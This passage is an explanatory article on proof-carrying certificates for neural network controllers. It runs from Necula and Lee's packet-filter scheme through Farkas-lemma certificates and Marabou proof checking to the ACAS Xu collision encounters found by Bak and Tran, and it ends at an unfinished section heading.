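# Proof-carrying certificates for small neural network controllers in medical devices and vehicles

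## What proof-carrying code is and what it would mean for a neural controller

Proof-carrying code is a scheme for running software from an untrusted source. The producer supplies a formal proof that the program has a stated property, and the consumer checks the proof by machine before running the program. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed it in 1996 for small pieces of code running inside an operating system. Researchers have recently begun to apply the idea to neural controllers, which are neural networks whose output sets or recommends a physical action, such as a drug dose or a steering angle. Some of these networks are small enough that a computer can prove statements about their output for every input in a range, whereas testing covers only a sample. A regulator or hospital might then check a proof of safety instead of relying on the manufacturer's test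 results.

### The packet filter

The main example in Necula and Lee (1996), *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, is the packet filter, a short routine that examines each packet arriving from the network and decides whether to pass it to an application. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a stray write to memory can crash the whole machine. The standard safeguard at the time was to write filters in a restricted language and check every memory access as it happened. Those filters ran about ten times slower than Necula and Lee's, which were checked entirely before their first run.

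The consumer (here the kernel's designers) first publishes a safety policy. The policy for packet filters let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also forbade changes to certain registers and backward jumps, the latter so that every filter terminates. Formally, a policy consists of a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, a set of axioms and proof rules, and a precondition, which lists what the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the filter. For example, the kernel guarantees that the packet is at least 64 bytes long, the minimum on an Ethernet network.

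The procedure works backwards through the code, one instruction at a time, and collects the conditions each instruction must meet to be safe. For an instruction that loads the eight bytes at offset 8 of the packet, the condition is that this address is readable. The complete statement, which Necula and Lee call the safety predicate, is that for all register values and memory states, if the precondition holds, then so do all the collected conditions. The proof for this load is short. The precondition makes every aligned eight-byte word that starts inside the packet readable, the packet has at least 64 bytes, and 8 is less than 64.

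The producer computes this statement, proves it using any tools it chooses, and ships the proof with the machine code. The consumer recomputes the statement from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. If the check succeeds, the code can run any number of times without further checks.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand and measured them on a 175-megahertz workstation:

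| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 780 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1,070 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2,350 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1,710 |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover ran without help, so checking a proof was thousands of times faster. For the last filter in the table, the time saved over 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the recorded network, made up for the time spent checking.

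Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), concludes that any alteration to the package in transit is either detected or harmless. If an attacker changes the code, the consumer will probably derive a different statement, which the old proof does not fit. If the attacker changes the proof, it is either broken or a proof of something else. An attacker might change both so that they match, but then the new code has a valid proof and obeys the policy. A digital signature offers much less, because it establishes only who sent the code, and a trusted sender can sign a faulty program.

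"Harmless" here means only that the code satisfies the policy. The packet-filter policy sets no condition on the filter's answer. An attacker could replace a filter for one port with a filter for another and attach a matching proof, and the kernel would accept it because the new filter also stays within its memory. This was acceptable to the kernel's designers, who wanted to protect memory, but it would not be acceptable to the maker of a dosing device.

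The consumer does not have to trust the producer or the program that found the proof (Necula and Lee describe their own prover as a toy). The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked certificate's claim to be true. It includes the checker (about five pages of C in their system), the procedure that derives the statement to be proved, the axioms, and an idealised model of the processor that leaves out caches, timing and interrupts.

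The axioms are surprisingly easy to get wrong. For example, x + y − y equals x on a 64-bit machine only if x is a valid register value to begin with. Necula admits he chose his rules of arithmetic "a bit haphazardly" and added more as he needed them. Even a flawless checker can accept a bad proof if one axiom is false. The proof also depends on its precondition, so it guarantees nothing if the kernel ever calls the filter on a packet shorter than 64 bytes.

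Proof-carrying code has recently been applied again to kernel extensions, the kind of code it started with. *VEP* (2025) includes a lightweight proof checker for compiled kernel extensions. A patch series proposed for Linux in November 2025, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, would move the hard reasoning to programs outside the kernel and have the kernel check only the resulting proof.

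### A network with 192 hidden neurons

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) fully describes a compact neural controller that recommends doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Its five inputs are the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and body weight. Each of the 128 neurons in the first layer multiplies these inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second layer of 64 neurons does the same with the 128 results. A single output neuron combines the second layer's 64 results into a dose and applies ReLU again so that the dose is never negative.

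Such a network has about 9,100 weights and constants to train, far fewer than a language model. Compact controllers typically have tens to hundreds of neurons.

As a program, this network is about as simple as a packet filter. It needs no loops that might never end and accesses no memory beyond its own tables, so proving memory safety would be easy and not very interesting. Proving something about the dose is much harder, because every ReLU is a conditional that depends on whether its input sum is positive. The 192 hidden neurons have 2<sup>192</sup> conceivable on/off combinations, around 6 × 10<sup>57</sup>, although a great many of them can never occur.

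Necula and Lee anticipated this difficulty, though not for neural networks. They warned that proofs could grow exponentially for programs with "long sequences of conditionals, with no intervening loops". They had not run into the problem, and suspected that people do not write such programs because they are hard to understand. Training a ReLU network always produces such a program. A solver, which is a large and untrusted program, therefore searches for either a proof or a counterexample. The next section explains how its answer becomes something a small checker can verify.

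### Splitting the proof in two

A proof about the patient needs more than a proof about the network's output, because the controller works in a closed loop. It recommends a dose, the body responds, and the response becomes part of the next input. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it, and W is a model of the world in which they operate.

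Let Φ be the system property, for instance that the drug concentration never exceeds a limit. Daggitt and colleagues look for a network property ψ that makes the following two statements provable:

1. ψ(N)
2. for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

Together, the two statements imply Φ(W(S(N))), the desired result. A solver proves the first. The second is proved in a proof assistant, a program in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks each step. The work is divided this way because a person can reason about the equations and rules that make up W and S, but can't interpret the weights of a trained network. In the vancomycin case, ψ requires, roughly, that the recommended dose always be small enough for its peak effect, added to the concentration already in the blood, to stay under the limit. The second proof shows, by induction on the number of doses, that any dosing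 rule with this property keeps the concentration under the limit indefinitely.

Because the second statement covers every f, its proof does not depend on the weights. A manufacturer that retrains the network has to redo only the proof of the first statement. Similarly, Necula proved once that any program with a valid proof under his policy reads only permitted memory. After that, each new program needed only its own small proof.

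Komendantskaya (2025) names the approach in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* and defines it as writing a program that contains a network and completing the proof that the program has the desired property. Her version requires three proofs because a network seldom receives raw quantities. Ordinary software rescales a temperature or a weight before it reaches the network, and may convert the output back afterwards. The first proof covers the bare network, the second shows that the network together with these conversions has the matching property in ordinary units, and the third covers the whole program. A mistake in the second step would leave a valid proof about the wrong quantity.

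She also argues that a network cannot learn these properties from training data alone, however good the data is, because the properties cover inputs that appear in no data set.

Present systems fall short of the 1996 scheme because no independent program checks the solver's answer. In the work of both Daggitt and colleagues and Sirman and colleagues, the proof assistant accepts the network property as an axiom because the solver answered yes. Vehicle, the specification language that connects the solver to the proof assistant, stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file so that users can detect later changes. Like a signature, the hash establishes that this is the file the solver examined, but the consumer must still trust the solver and Vehicle. Komendantskaya lists checkable certificates among the open challenges and points out that even solvers that are complete in theory have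 bugs that can make their answers wrong.

Others have applied the idea to larger networks. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to parts of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Some researchers want to extend the scheme to advanced AI generally, a proposal discussed in a later section.

### What lies outside the proof

Even a perfect certificate for both statements would leave two links unproved. The first is between W and the world. Sirman and colleagues model the body as a single well-mixed volume that absorbs and clears the drug at constant rates, and they acknowledge that more accurate models exist. The packet filter also relied on an assumption about its surroundings, the precondition. The kernel could make that assumption true by calling the filter only on proper packets, but a hospital cannot make a patient's kidneys clear vancomycin at the rate in the model.

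The second link connects N to the code in the device. The solver and the proof assistant treat the network as a function on exact numbers, but a device computes with rounded ones, and engineers may have converted the network to fit a cheaper chip. Daggitt and colleagues note that verified networks are often deployed on custom hardware, and that they know of no proof assistant that supports this step. Necula and Lee had an advantage here too, because their consumer derived the statement from the machine code that was about to run.

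In a regulated device, the manufacturer is the obvious producer because it trains the network and has the time and computing power to run a solver. Nobody would need to audit the training, just as nobody needs to verify the compiler in the original scheme, as described in *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009). The consumer could be a regulator, which would check the certificate once before the device goes on sale, or a hospital, which would check it on installation. It could also be the device's own loader, the program that installs updates, which would reject any new network file without a valid certificate. The loader would be the closest parallel to the kernel.

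Who checks the certificate affects what it can cover. Sirman and colleagues give their solver fixed values for the rates at which a patient absorbs and clears the drug, so each run covers one set of rates. A patient with failing kidneys would need a new run and a new certificate, which a regulator cannot check years in advance. Someone on the ward, or the device itself, would have to check it, unless the manufacturer proved the network property for a range of rates at once.

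In the original scheme, the consumer writes the policy because the consumer bears the risk. If the manufacturer of a dosing device writes both the policy and the proof, the hospital can learn from a successful check only that the device meets the manufacturer's own policy.

The policies of the 1990s were much narrower. Necula's main example in 1997 was a hand-written routine that adds up a list of integers, and the policy required it to respect how a compiler for the programming language ML lays out lists and pairs in memory. Every term in that policy refers to something inside a computer, which engineers had designed and could describe exactly. Policies for neural controllers also have to cover things outside the computer, such as a patient's blood and kidneys for dosing or the wind for steering. Each case therefore raises the question of what follows for the patient or passenger when the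 checker accepts a certificate, and how much of that depends on assumptions no checker can test.

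## How a solver's answer becomes a proof that can be checked

To accept a solver's yes without trusting the solver, a consumer needs evidence that a small checker can verify. For a ReLU network, this evidence is a tree of cases with a list of numbers at the end of each branch. Checking it takes little more than multiplication and addition.

### Searching for a counterexample

Suppose a manufacturer claims that a network's output stays under a limit for every input in some range. The solver searches that range for an input whose output breaks the limit. If it shows that no such input exists, the claim is true.

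The solver treats this search as a list of constraints on unknown numbers. Each neuron contributes two unknowns, the sum s that goes into its ReLU and the value z that comes out. Every s is a weighted total of earlier values plus a constant, which makes it a linear equation. The input range and the broken limit are linear inequalities. Only the ReLUs are not linear, and each of them allows two linear cases:

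- inactive: s ≤ 0 and z = 0
- active: s ≥ 0 and z = s

A solver of this type first ignores the ReLUs and checks whether the linear constraints alone have a solution. If they have none, the search ends. If they have one that also satisfies the ReLUs, it is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a ReLU, splits the problem into its two cases and repeats the process on each. The splits form a tree. If every branch ends in linear constraints that contradict each other, no counterexample exists.

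Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The answer that none exists comes with nothing to run.

### Wrong answers from solvers

By 2022 researchers had already observed multiple errors in these tools, according to Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Some errors are ordinary programming bugs. Others come from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. Solvers use it because exact arithmetic is slow, and the errors can build up as a search reworks the same large set of equations again and again. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, cite a demonstration by Jia and Rinard in 2020 that an attacker can exploit such errors to refute robustness claims. (A robustness claim states that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer.)

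VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network solvers, awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for giving up, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. But *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in earlier years, rounding could let two contradictory answers both count as correct. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by less than a small tolerance, so one solver could prove a property for the stated range while another "refuted" it with an input just outside that range.

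In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the range. If the output misses the forbidden region by at most 0.0001, the solver still gets full points, but the organisers no longer use its counterexample to penalise other solvers that answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because their own reference run of the network also rounds.

Under these rules, a "holds" answer needs no evidence. When solvers disagree, the organisers accept the claimed violation if its counterexample works, and otherwise accept "holds". A false "holds" therefore earns 10 points whenever no rival finds a working counterexample. One entrant, ACT, runs sample inputs through the network and compares the results with its computed bounds. This check can expose a mistake in ACT's code but can't rule one out.

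### Farkas' lemma

The missing evidence comes from an old theorem about linear inequalities. Write the constraints at the end of a branch as Av ≤ b, where v is the list of unknowns and each row of A and b is one inequality. Farkas' lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

1. some v satisfies every inequality
2. there is a list of multipliers y, one for each inequality, with y ≥ 0, y<sup>T</sup>A = 0 and y<sup>T</sup>b < 0

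The second condition means that if we multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add the results, the unknowns cancel and leave 0 ≤ (a negative number). This is false, so no v can satisfy all the inequalities.

This argument proves the easy half of the lemma, which is enough to check a certificate. The harder half is that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints contradict each other, so a solver that finds a contradiction can always produce a certificate for it.

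The proof for a whole network is the tree of splits with a list of multipliers at each leaf. The checker confirms that the constraints at the root match the network and the claim. It then confirms that every split covers both cases of one ReLU in the network and that the multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction.

### A dose limiter worked in full

For a network with two ReLUs, a bound on the output can be proved by hand. Let N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x is a requested dose between 0 and 2. The claim is that N(x) ≤ 1. Up to x = 1, the second ReLU outputs 0, so the request passes through unchanged. Above 1, the second ReLU outputs the excess, x − 1, which the network subtracts from x, so the output stays at 1.

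The two ReLUs output z₁ and z₂, so N(x) = z₁ − z₂. The proof assumes there is a counterexample with z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1.1. The first ReLU needs no split because x is never negative, so z₁ = x. Splitting on the second gives two branches. The table lists the inequalities and their multipliers, with a blank where a branch does not use an inequality.

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier, second ReLU inactive | Multiplier, second ReLU active |
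|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ − x ≤ 0 | first ReLU is active | 1 | 1 |
| x ≤ 1 | second ReLU is inactive | 1 | |
| −z₂ ≤ 0 | second ReLU outputs 0 | 1 | |
| x − z₂ ≤ 1 | second ReLU outputs x − 1 | | 1 |
| −z₁ + z₂ ≤ −1.1 | assumed counterexample | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | 0 ≤ −0.1 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |

In the inactive branch, the left-hand sides add up to z₁ − x + x − z₂ − z₁ + z₂ = 0 and the right-hand sides to 0 + 1 + 0 − 1.1 = −0.1, which gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.1. The active branch reaches the same contradiction with three inequalities. If any multiplier in the table were 2 instead of 1, an unknown would not cancel and the checker would reject the proof. The multipliers are all 1 only because this network's weights are all 1 or −1. A trained network has fractional weights, and its certificates have fractional multipliers.

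This proves only that N(x) is below 1.1. Adding up the rows without the assumed counterexample proves the claim itself, because it gives z₁ − z₂ ≤ 1 in both branches. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, calls the multipliers for such a sum an entailment certificate and gives exact checkers for both entailment and contradiction certificates.

The split was also unnecessary. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so x − z₂ ≤ 1 holds in both branches, and the active column alone proves the claim for the whole range. Solvers search extensively for such shortcuts because each split they avoid removes a whole branch from both the tree and the certificate.

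### Proofs from the Marabou solver

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a solver built around the simplex algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex derives new equations by multiplying the original ones by coefficients and adding them. Their version records those coefficients next to each derived equation. When the solver reaches a contradiction, the recorded coefficients give the multipliers for the proof.

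The solver can also tighten the bounds on its variables many thousands of times in one run. Storing a proof of each improvement would take too much memory, so the solver keeps one list of coefficients for each current bound and overwrites it when the bound improves.

Some steps use the ReLU itself and have no Farkas certificate. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. The solver records such a step as a lemma and names the rule that justifies it. The checker must have the list of permitted rules in advance, so these rules are part of the trusted base, like Necula's axioms of arithmetic.

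Isac and colleagues tested 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs. They tried four properties on each network, 180 queries in all, and Marabou reported that no counterexample existed for 113 of them. The proofs for those 113 queries had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each.

The checker failed to confirm 77 of those leaves. Isac and colleagues passed them to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which found a contradiction in each one in under 20 seconds. So Marabou's answers were right, but some of its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding. The bad leaves were spread over 16 of the 113 queries, so a user who insisted on complete certificates would have rejected about one correct result in seven. Isac and colleagues suggest running the fast solver first and sending the few leaves that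 fail the check to a precise one. If the precise solver also produces proofs, the user can insert them into the tree and doesn't have to trust that solver either.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. That figure does not include all the added time, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, and the certificate does not cover that step.

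On average, checking was faster than solving "by a factor of 66.5%", which could mean it took either a third or two-thirds as long. Either way, the advantage is much smaller than for Necula and Lee's packet filters, where checking was thousands of times faster than finding the proof. A network's certificate follows the solver's whole search tree, so a long search tends to produce a long proof.

### A checker with its own proof

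Marabou's original checker is a C++ program inside Marabou and also uses floating-point arithmetic. It is far simpler than the solver, but users still have to trust it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a system that can run code and prove that same code correct.

Exact arithmetic matters because the check at each leaf ends by testing whether a number is negative, and a rounding error can give a number close to zero the wrong sign. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 6 × 10<sup>−17</sup> instead of 0. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length, so it always gets the sign right.

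Desmartin and colleagues proved three things in Imandra:

- If the multipliers at a leaf produce a contradiction, the linear constraints there have no solution.
- The two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility.
- All eight of Marabou's rules for ReLU lemmas are correct.

Desmartin and colleagues have not yet combined these results into the theorem a user would want, which is that no counterexample exists whenever the checker accepts a whole tree. Komendantskaya describes the work as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, while Desmartin and colleagues claim only a "certified core".

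Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on 90 queries about a network that steers a small wheeled robot. Both accepted every proof, but the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds. They attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, and they expect to reduce it. A regulator that checks a device once could wait two minutes, but proofs with thousands of leaves might take much longer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), a paper on the wider field, suggests writing the same checking algorithm in several languages to explore this trade-off between precision and speed.

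Even a fully proved checker would depend on the software that translates the network file and the property into constraints. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language for properties, had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and these differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar. As with packet filters, the consumer would itself have to derive the statement to be proved, using a parser it trusts.

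### Smaller proofs and faster solvers

The certificate for a single leaf can be small. Gokavarapu proves that if a contradictory system has d unknowns, some certificate for it uses at most d + 1 of the inequalities, however many the system contains. The dose limiter has three unknowns, and its inactive branch uses four inequalities, which is the maximum. The vancomycin network has around 390 unknowns, so each leaf of its proof would need at most about 390 multipliers. The multipliers can be exact fractions even if the solver that found them used rounded arithmetic. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check a certificate grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions.

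A Marabou proof can become large because of the number of leaves and lemmas it contains. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the proof's size depends heavily on how many splits the solver made, and that storing the whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. Many of the stored lemmas play no part in the final contradiction.

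*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that removes lemmas the proof doesn't need. Whenever the solver closes a leaf, the algorithm finds the lemmas that supplied the bounds in the contradiction, then traces the earlier lemmas they depended on back to the root. It deletes the rest. A second pass looks for dependencies that the proof can do without. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the solver's running time.

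Proofs can also speed up the search that produces them. *PICID* (2025) uses proofs for clause learning, in which a solver records combinations of ReLU cases it has proved impossible and then avoids them.

All of this concerns solvers that work like Marabou. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on another method. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the network on a graphics processor, splitting cases when the bounds are too loose. (The shortcut in the dose limiter, that z₂ is never below x − 1, is one such line.)

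TorchLean, the system George and colleagues describe, can check certificates in this style. A certificate lists a range for the input of every neuron, the lines chosen to enclose each ReLU, and any case splits. A checker written in the proof assistant Lean recalculates the bounds and accepts the certificate only if the listed bounds agree with its own and prove the property.

TorchLean's checked methods proved at most 6 of 30 problems about networks that read handwritten digits. A version of the same bounding method running outside Lean proved 13 in about 8 seconds, but George and colleagues do not count its results as verified until Lean has repeated them. Even the 6 rest on an assumption that Desmartin and colleagues' checker avoids, because Lean repeated the bounds in fast floating-point arithmetic, which its logical core cannot reason about.

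TorchLean has a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is slow. In an example with a neural controller, one stage of the search for violations of a stability condition took about 1,212 seconds with the precise model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

### How far solvers can go

Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, even when the network uses only ReLUs and the property only sets upper and lower limits on inputs and outputs. A counterexample is always quick to check, but no known method can always find one or rule one out quickly. Isac and colleagues noted in 2022 that if every true property had a reasonably short proof that no counterexample exists, NP would equal coNP. Whether it does is an open question, but most complexity theorists expect that it does not. Some networks may therefore have true properties with no short certificate of any kind.

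In the worst case, a solver that splits cases produces a tree that doubles in size with each additional ReLU. Making the proof 82% smaller would offset only about two and a half doublings. Practical problems are usually much easier because the input range determines in advance whether many of the ReLUs are active, as it did for the first ReLU in the dose limiter.

Ladner and colleagues list eleven teams in the 2026 competition, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The competition includes networks much larger than any compact controller. Its benchmarks range from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, a large image classifier, and a vision transformer. α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark, though a solver can enter a benchmark and still run out of time on many of its problems. Marabou,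 the source of nearly all the checked proofs described here, is not among the 13 tools listed.

For controllers, the width of the input range can matter as much as the size of the network. A typical competition problem about an image classifier allows only small changes to a single picture, so many ReLUs stay active or stay inactive for all the allowed inputs. A dosing property has to hold for every permitted patient and drug level, so the state of far more ReLUs depends on the input, and even the vancomycin network may need a great many splits.

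## An aircraft collision advisory network: single answers proved, encounters unsafe

A device can be unsafe even when a checked proof about its neural network is valid. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In 2017, researchers proved several properties of neural networks built for it. In 2022, other researchers found encounters in which those networks steer an aircraft into a near-collision. The networks are research prototypes, not the certified aircraft system.

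### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft (the ownship) how to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a replacement that needs less than 3 megabytes. It consists of 45 networks and has seven inputs:

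- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v<sub>own</sub> and v<sub>int</sub>, the two speeds in feet per second
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The last two inputs, τ and the previous advisory, select the network. There is one network for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. The selected network passes the other five inputs through six layers of 50 ReLUs and scores each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). Each network has about 13,300 weights and constants, roughly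 one and a half times as many as the vancomycin network.

### Proofs about single advisories

Katz and colleagues built a solver, also called Reluplex, and tried ten properties on these networks. Two of them are as follows, where s is a score and angles are in radians, measured anticlockwise:

1. If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network does not answer "clear of conflict". Formally, if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v<sub>own</sub> ≥ 980 and v<sub>int</sub> ≥ 960, then s<sub>clear</sub> is not the lowest score.
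2. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Formally, if 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v<sub>own</sub> ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v<sub>int</sub> ≤ 400, then s<sub>strong right</sub> is the lowest score.

Reluplex proved the first property for 42 networks in a total of about 7.8 hours. The second property applies only to the network for aircraft at the same altitude with no turn in progress, and proving it took 5.4 hours.

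Other properties failed, including one requiring that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification. A violation of another property exposed a real disagreement with the table, which they planned to remove by retraining.

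Reluplex timed out on a property that covered the full range of distances, angles and speeds. It also used floating-point arithmetic and produced no certificates. Isac and colleagues later produced proofs for many queries about ACAS Xu networks.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop of networks and aircraft. They assumed that the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, the sensors are perfect, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

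A near mid-air collision, in their definition, means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they have no vertical separation. Bak and Tran started from all such states and worked backwards:

1. They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 cells. A cell covers up to 500 feet of position, 100 feet per second of each speed and 1.5 degrees of heading, for one previous advisory and one of two cases (level flight or closing altitude).
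2. For each cell, they calculated exactly which states could have led there from one second earlier. This is easy because the equations of motion are linear while the ownship holds a steady turn, so multiplying by a matrix runs them backwards.
3. They covered those earlier states with a grid and ran the networks once for each grid cell. They kept only the cells where a network gives the advisory that leads towards the collision.
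4. They repeated this from the cells they had kept, until either no cells remained or one lay more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) from the intruder, which is outside the system's range. Such a cell is a legitimate starting point that ends in a collision.

This method avoids the difficulty that ReLUs cause for solvers, because the computer only has to run the networks on a finite list of inputs. But it analyses a system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so Bak and Tran took each starting point that led to a collision and replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again.

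They usually found a collision with the original networks in less than a minute. They describe four in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Length of encounter (s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 | The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get away |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 | The ownship is clear of the intruder's path and the network turns it back |
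| 964 | 1,198 | 75 | The network keeps ordering a right turn in the last few seconds |
| 111 | 390 | 159 | The network switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second encounter is the most worrying because the system causes the collision. Based on the starting position and speed, the intruder would have passed about 4,250 feet away if the ownship had flown straight. Instead, the network ordered more than 50 right turns in a row, and the aircraft ended up 254 feet apart.

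Some of these encounters are extreme. In the first three, the intruder flies at 750 miles per hour or more, and in the third the final distance is 498.5 feet, which barely counts as a collision. The fourth is harder to dismiss because its speeds are about 76 and 266 miles per hour. The speeds in all four are within the range the designers trained the networks for. The results do not show whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters.

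Random testing finds such cases only occasionally. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, the number the developers had used to evaluate the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged about 17 collisions, nearly all with a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. When the altitude difference was closing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

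They also proved safety for a fast ownship, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the system that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could be attractive for certification, because the network then behaves like a large lookup table and its size and structure no longer affect the proof.

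### Why the proved properties did not prevent collisions

The collisions are consistent with the 2017 proofs. In the first property above, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways only about 20 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises. In the second property, they are at most 400 feet apart at the same altitude, which Bak and Tran already count as a near mid-air collision.

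Katz and colleagues wanted to check that the networks gave consistent and sensible advice. They did not claim to have proved the aircraft safe, but they suggested combining their method with earlier work on safe regions to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

Reluplex proved that the networks have several properties, each written ψ(N) in the notation of Daggitt and colleagues. A safety proof also has to show that any controller with those properties keeps the aircraft apart, and nobody had proved that claim. Bak and Tran's encounters show that it is false, because the aircraft collide even though the networks have the proved properties.

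A collision can also build up from advisories that look reasonable one at a time. In the 159-second encounter, the intruder's direction passes the point directly behind the ownship, where θ jumps from −π to π. The physical situation barely changes, but the network receives a very different number and reverses the turn. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. To rule out such a sequence, a network property has to account for where each advisory leaves the aircraft one second later.

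### Computing every reachable state

One way to prove closed-loop safety is reachability analysis. A tool starts with a set of initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in after the first control step. It repeats this from the new set, up to a chosen time. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe until then. (Bak and Tran's search is a backward version of this.)

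The sets are usually larger than the exact ones, which would take too much computation. The excess can grow at every step until the set overlaps the unsafe region, even though the real system never enters it. The tool must then return "unknown".

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results from an annual friendly competition for such tools. Four tools took part, and the 12 benchmarks last between 0.4 and 40 seconds. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 problems, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One of the 14 proofs covers a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specifies. CORA took about 33 seconds to verify five seconds of flight by a small four-rotor drone. It could not verify 40 seconds of a spacecraft docking, because the computed set "explodes over time", although the simulations looked stable.

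The competition includes VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises the pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, each with 100 ReLUs. The intruder starts between 129 and 133 feet below the ownship, 25 seconds before the two meet, and the ownship is descending at one of four speeds. The networks must keep the aircraft at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

The full benchmark lets the pilot choose an acceleration after most advisories, but a tool may instead assume that the pilot follows a fixed rule. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, CORA proved the two slower descents safe and found violations for the two faster ones. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together, CORA proved only the slowest descent safe. Each answer took less than a quarter of a second.

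After ten seconds the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting, so a violation is not yet a near-collision, and a pass does not cover the moment when they meet.

### Proofs with no time limit

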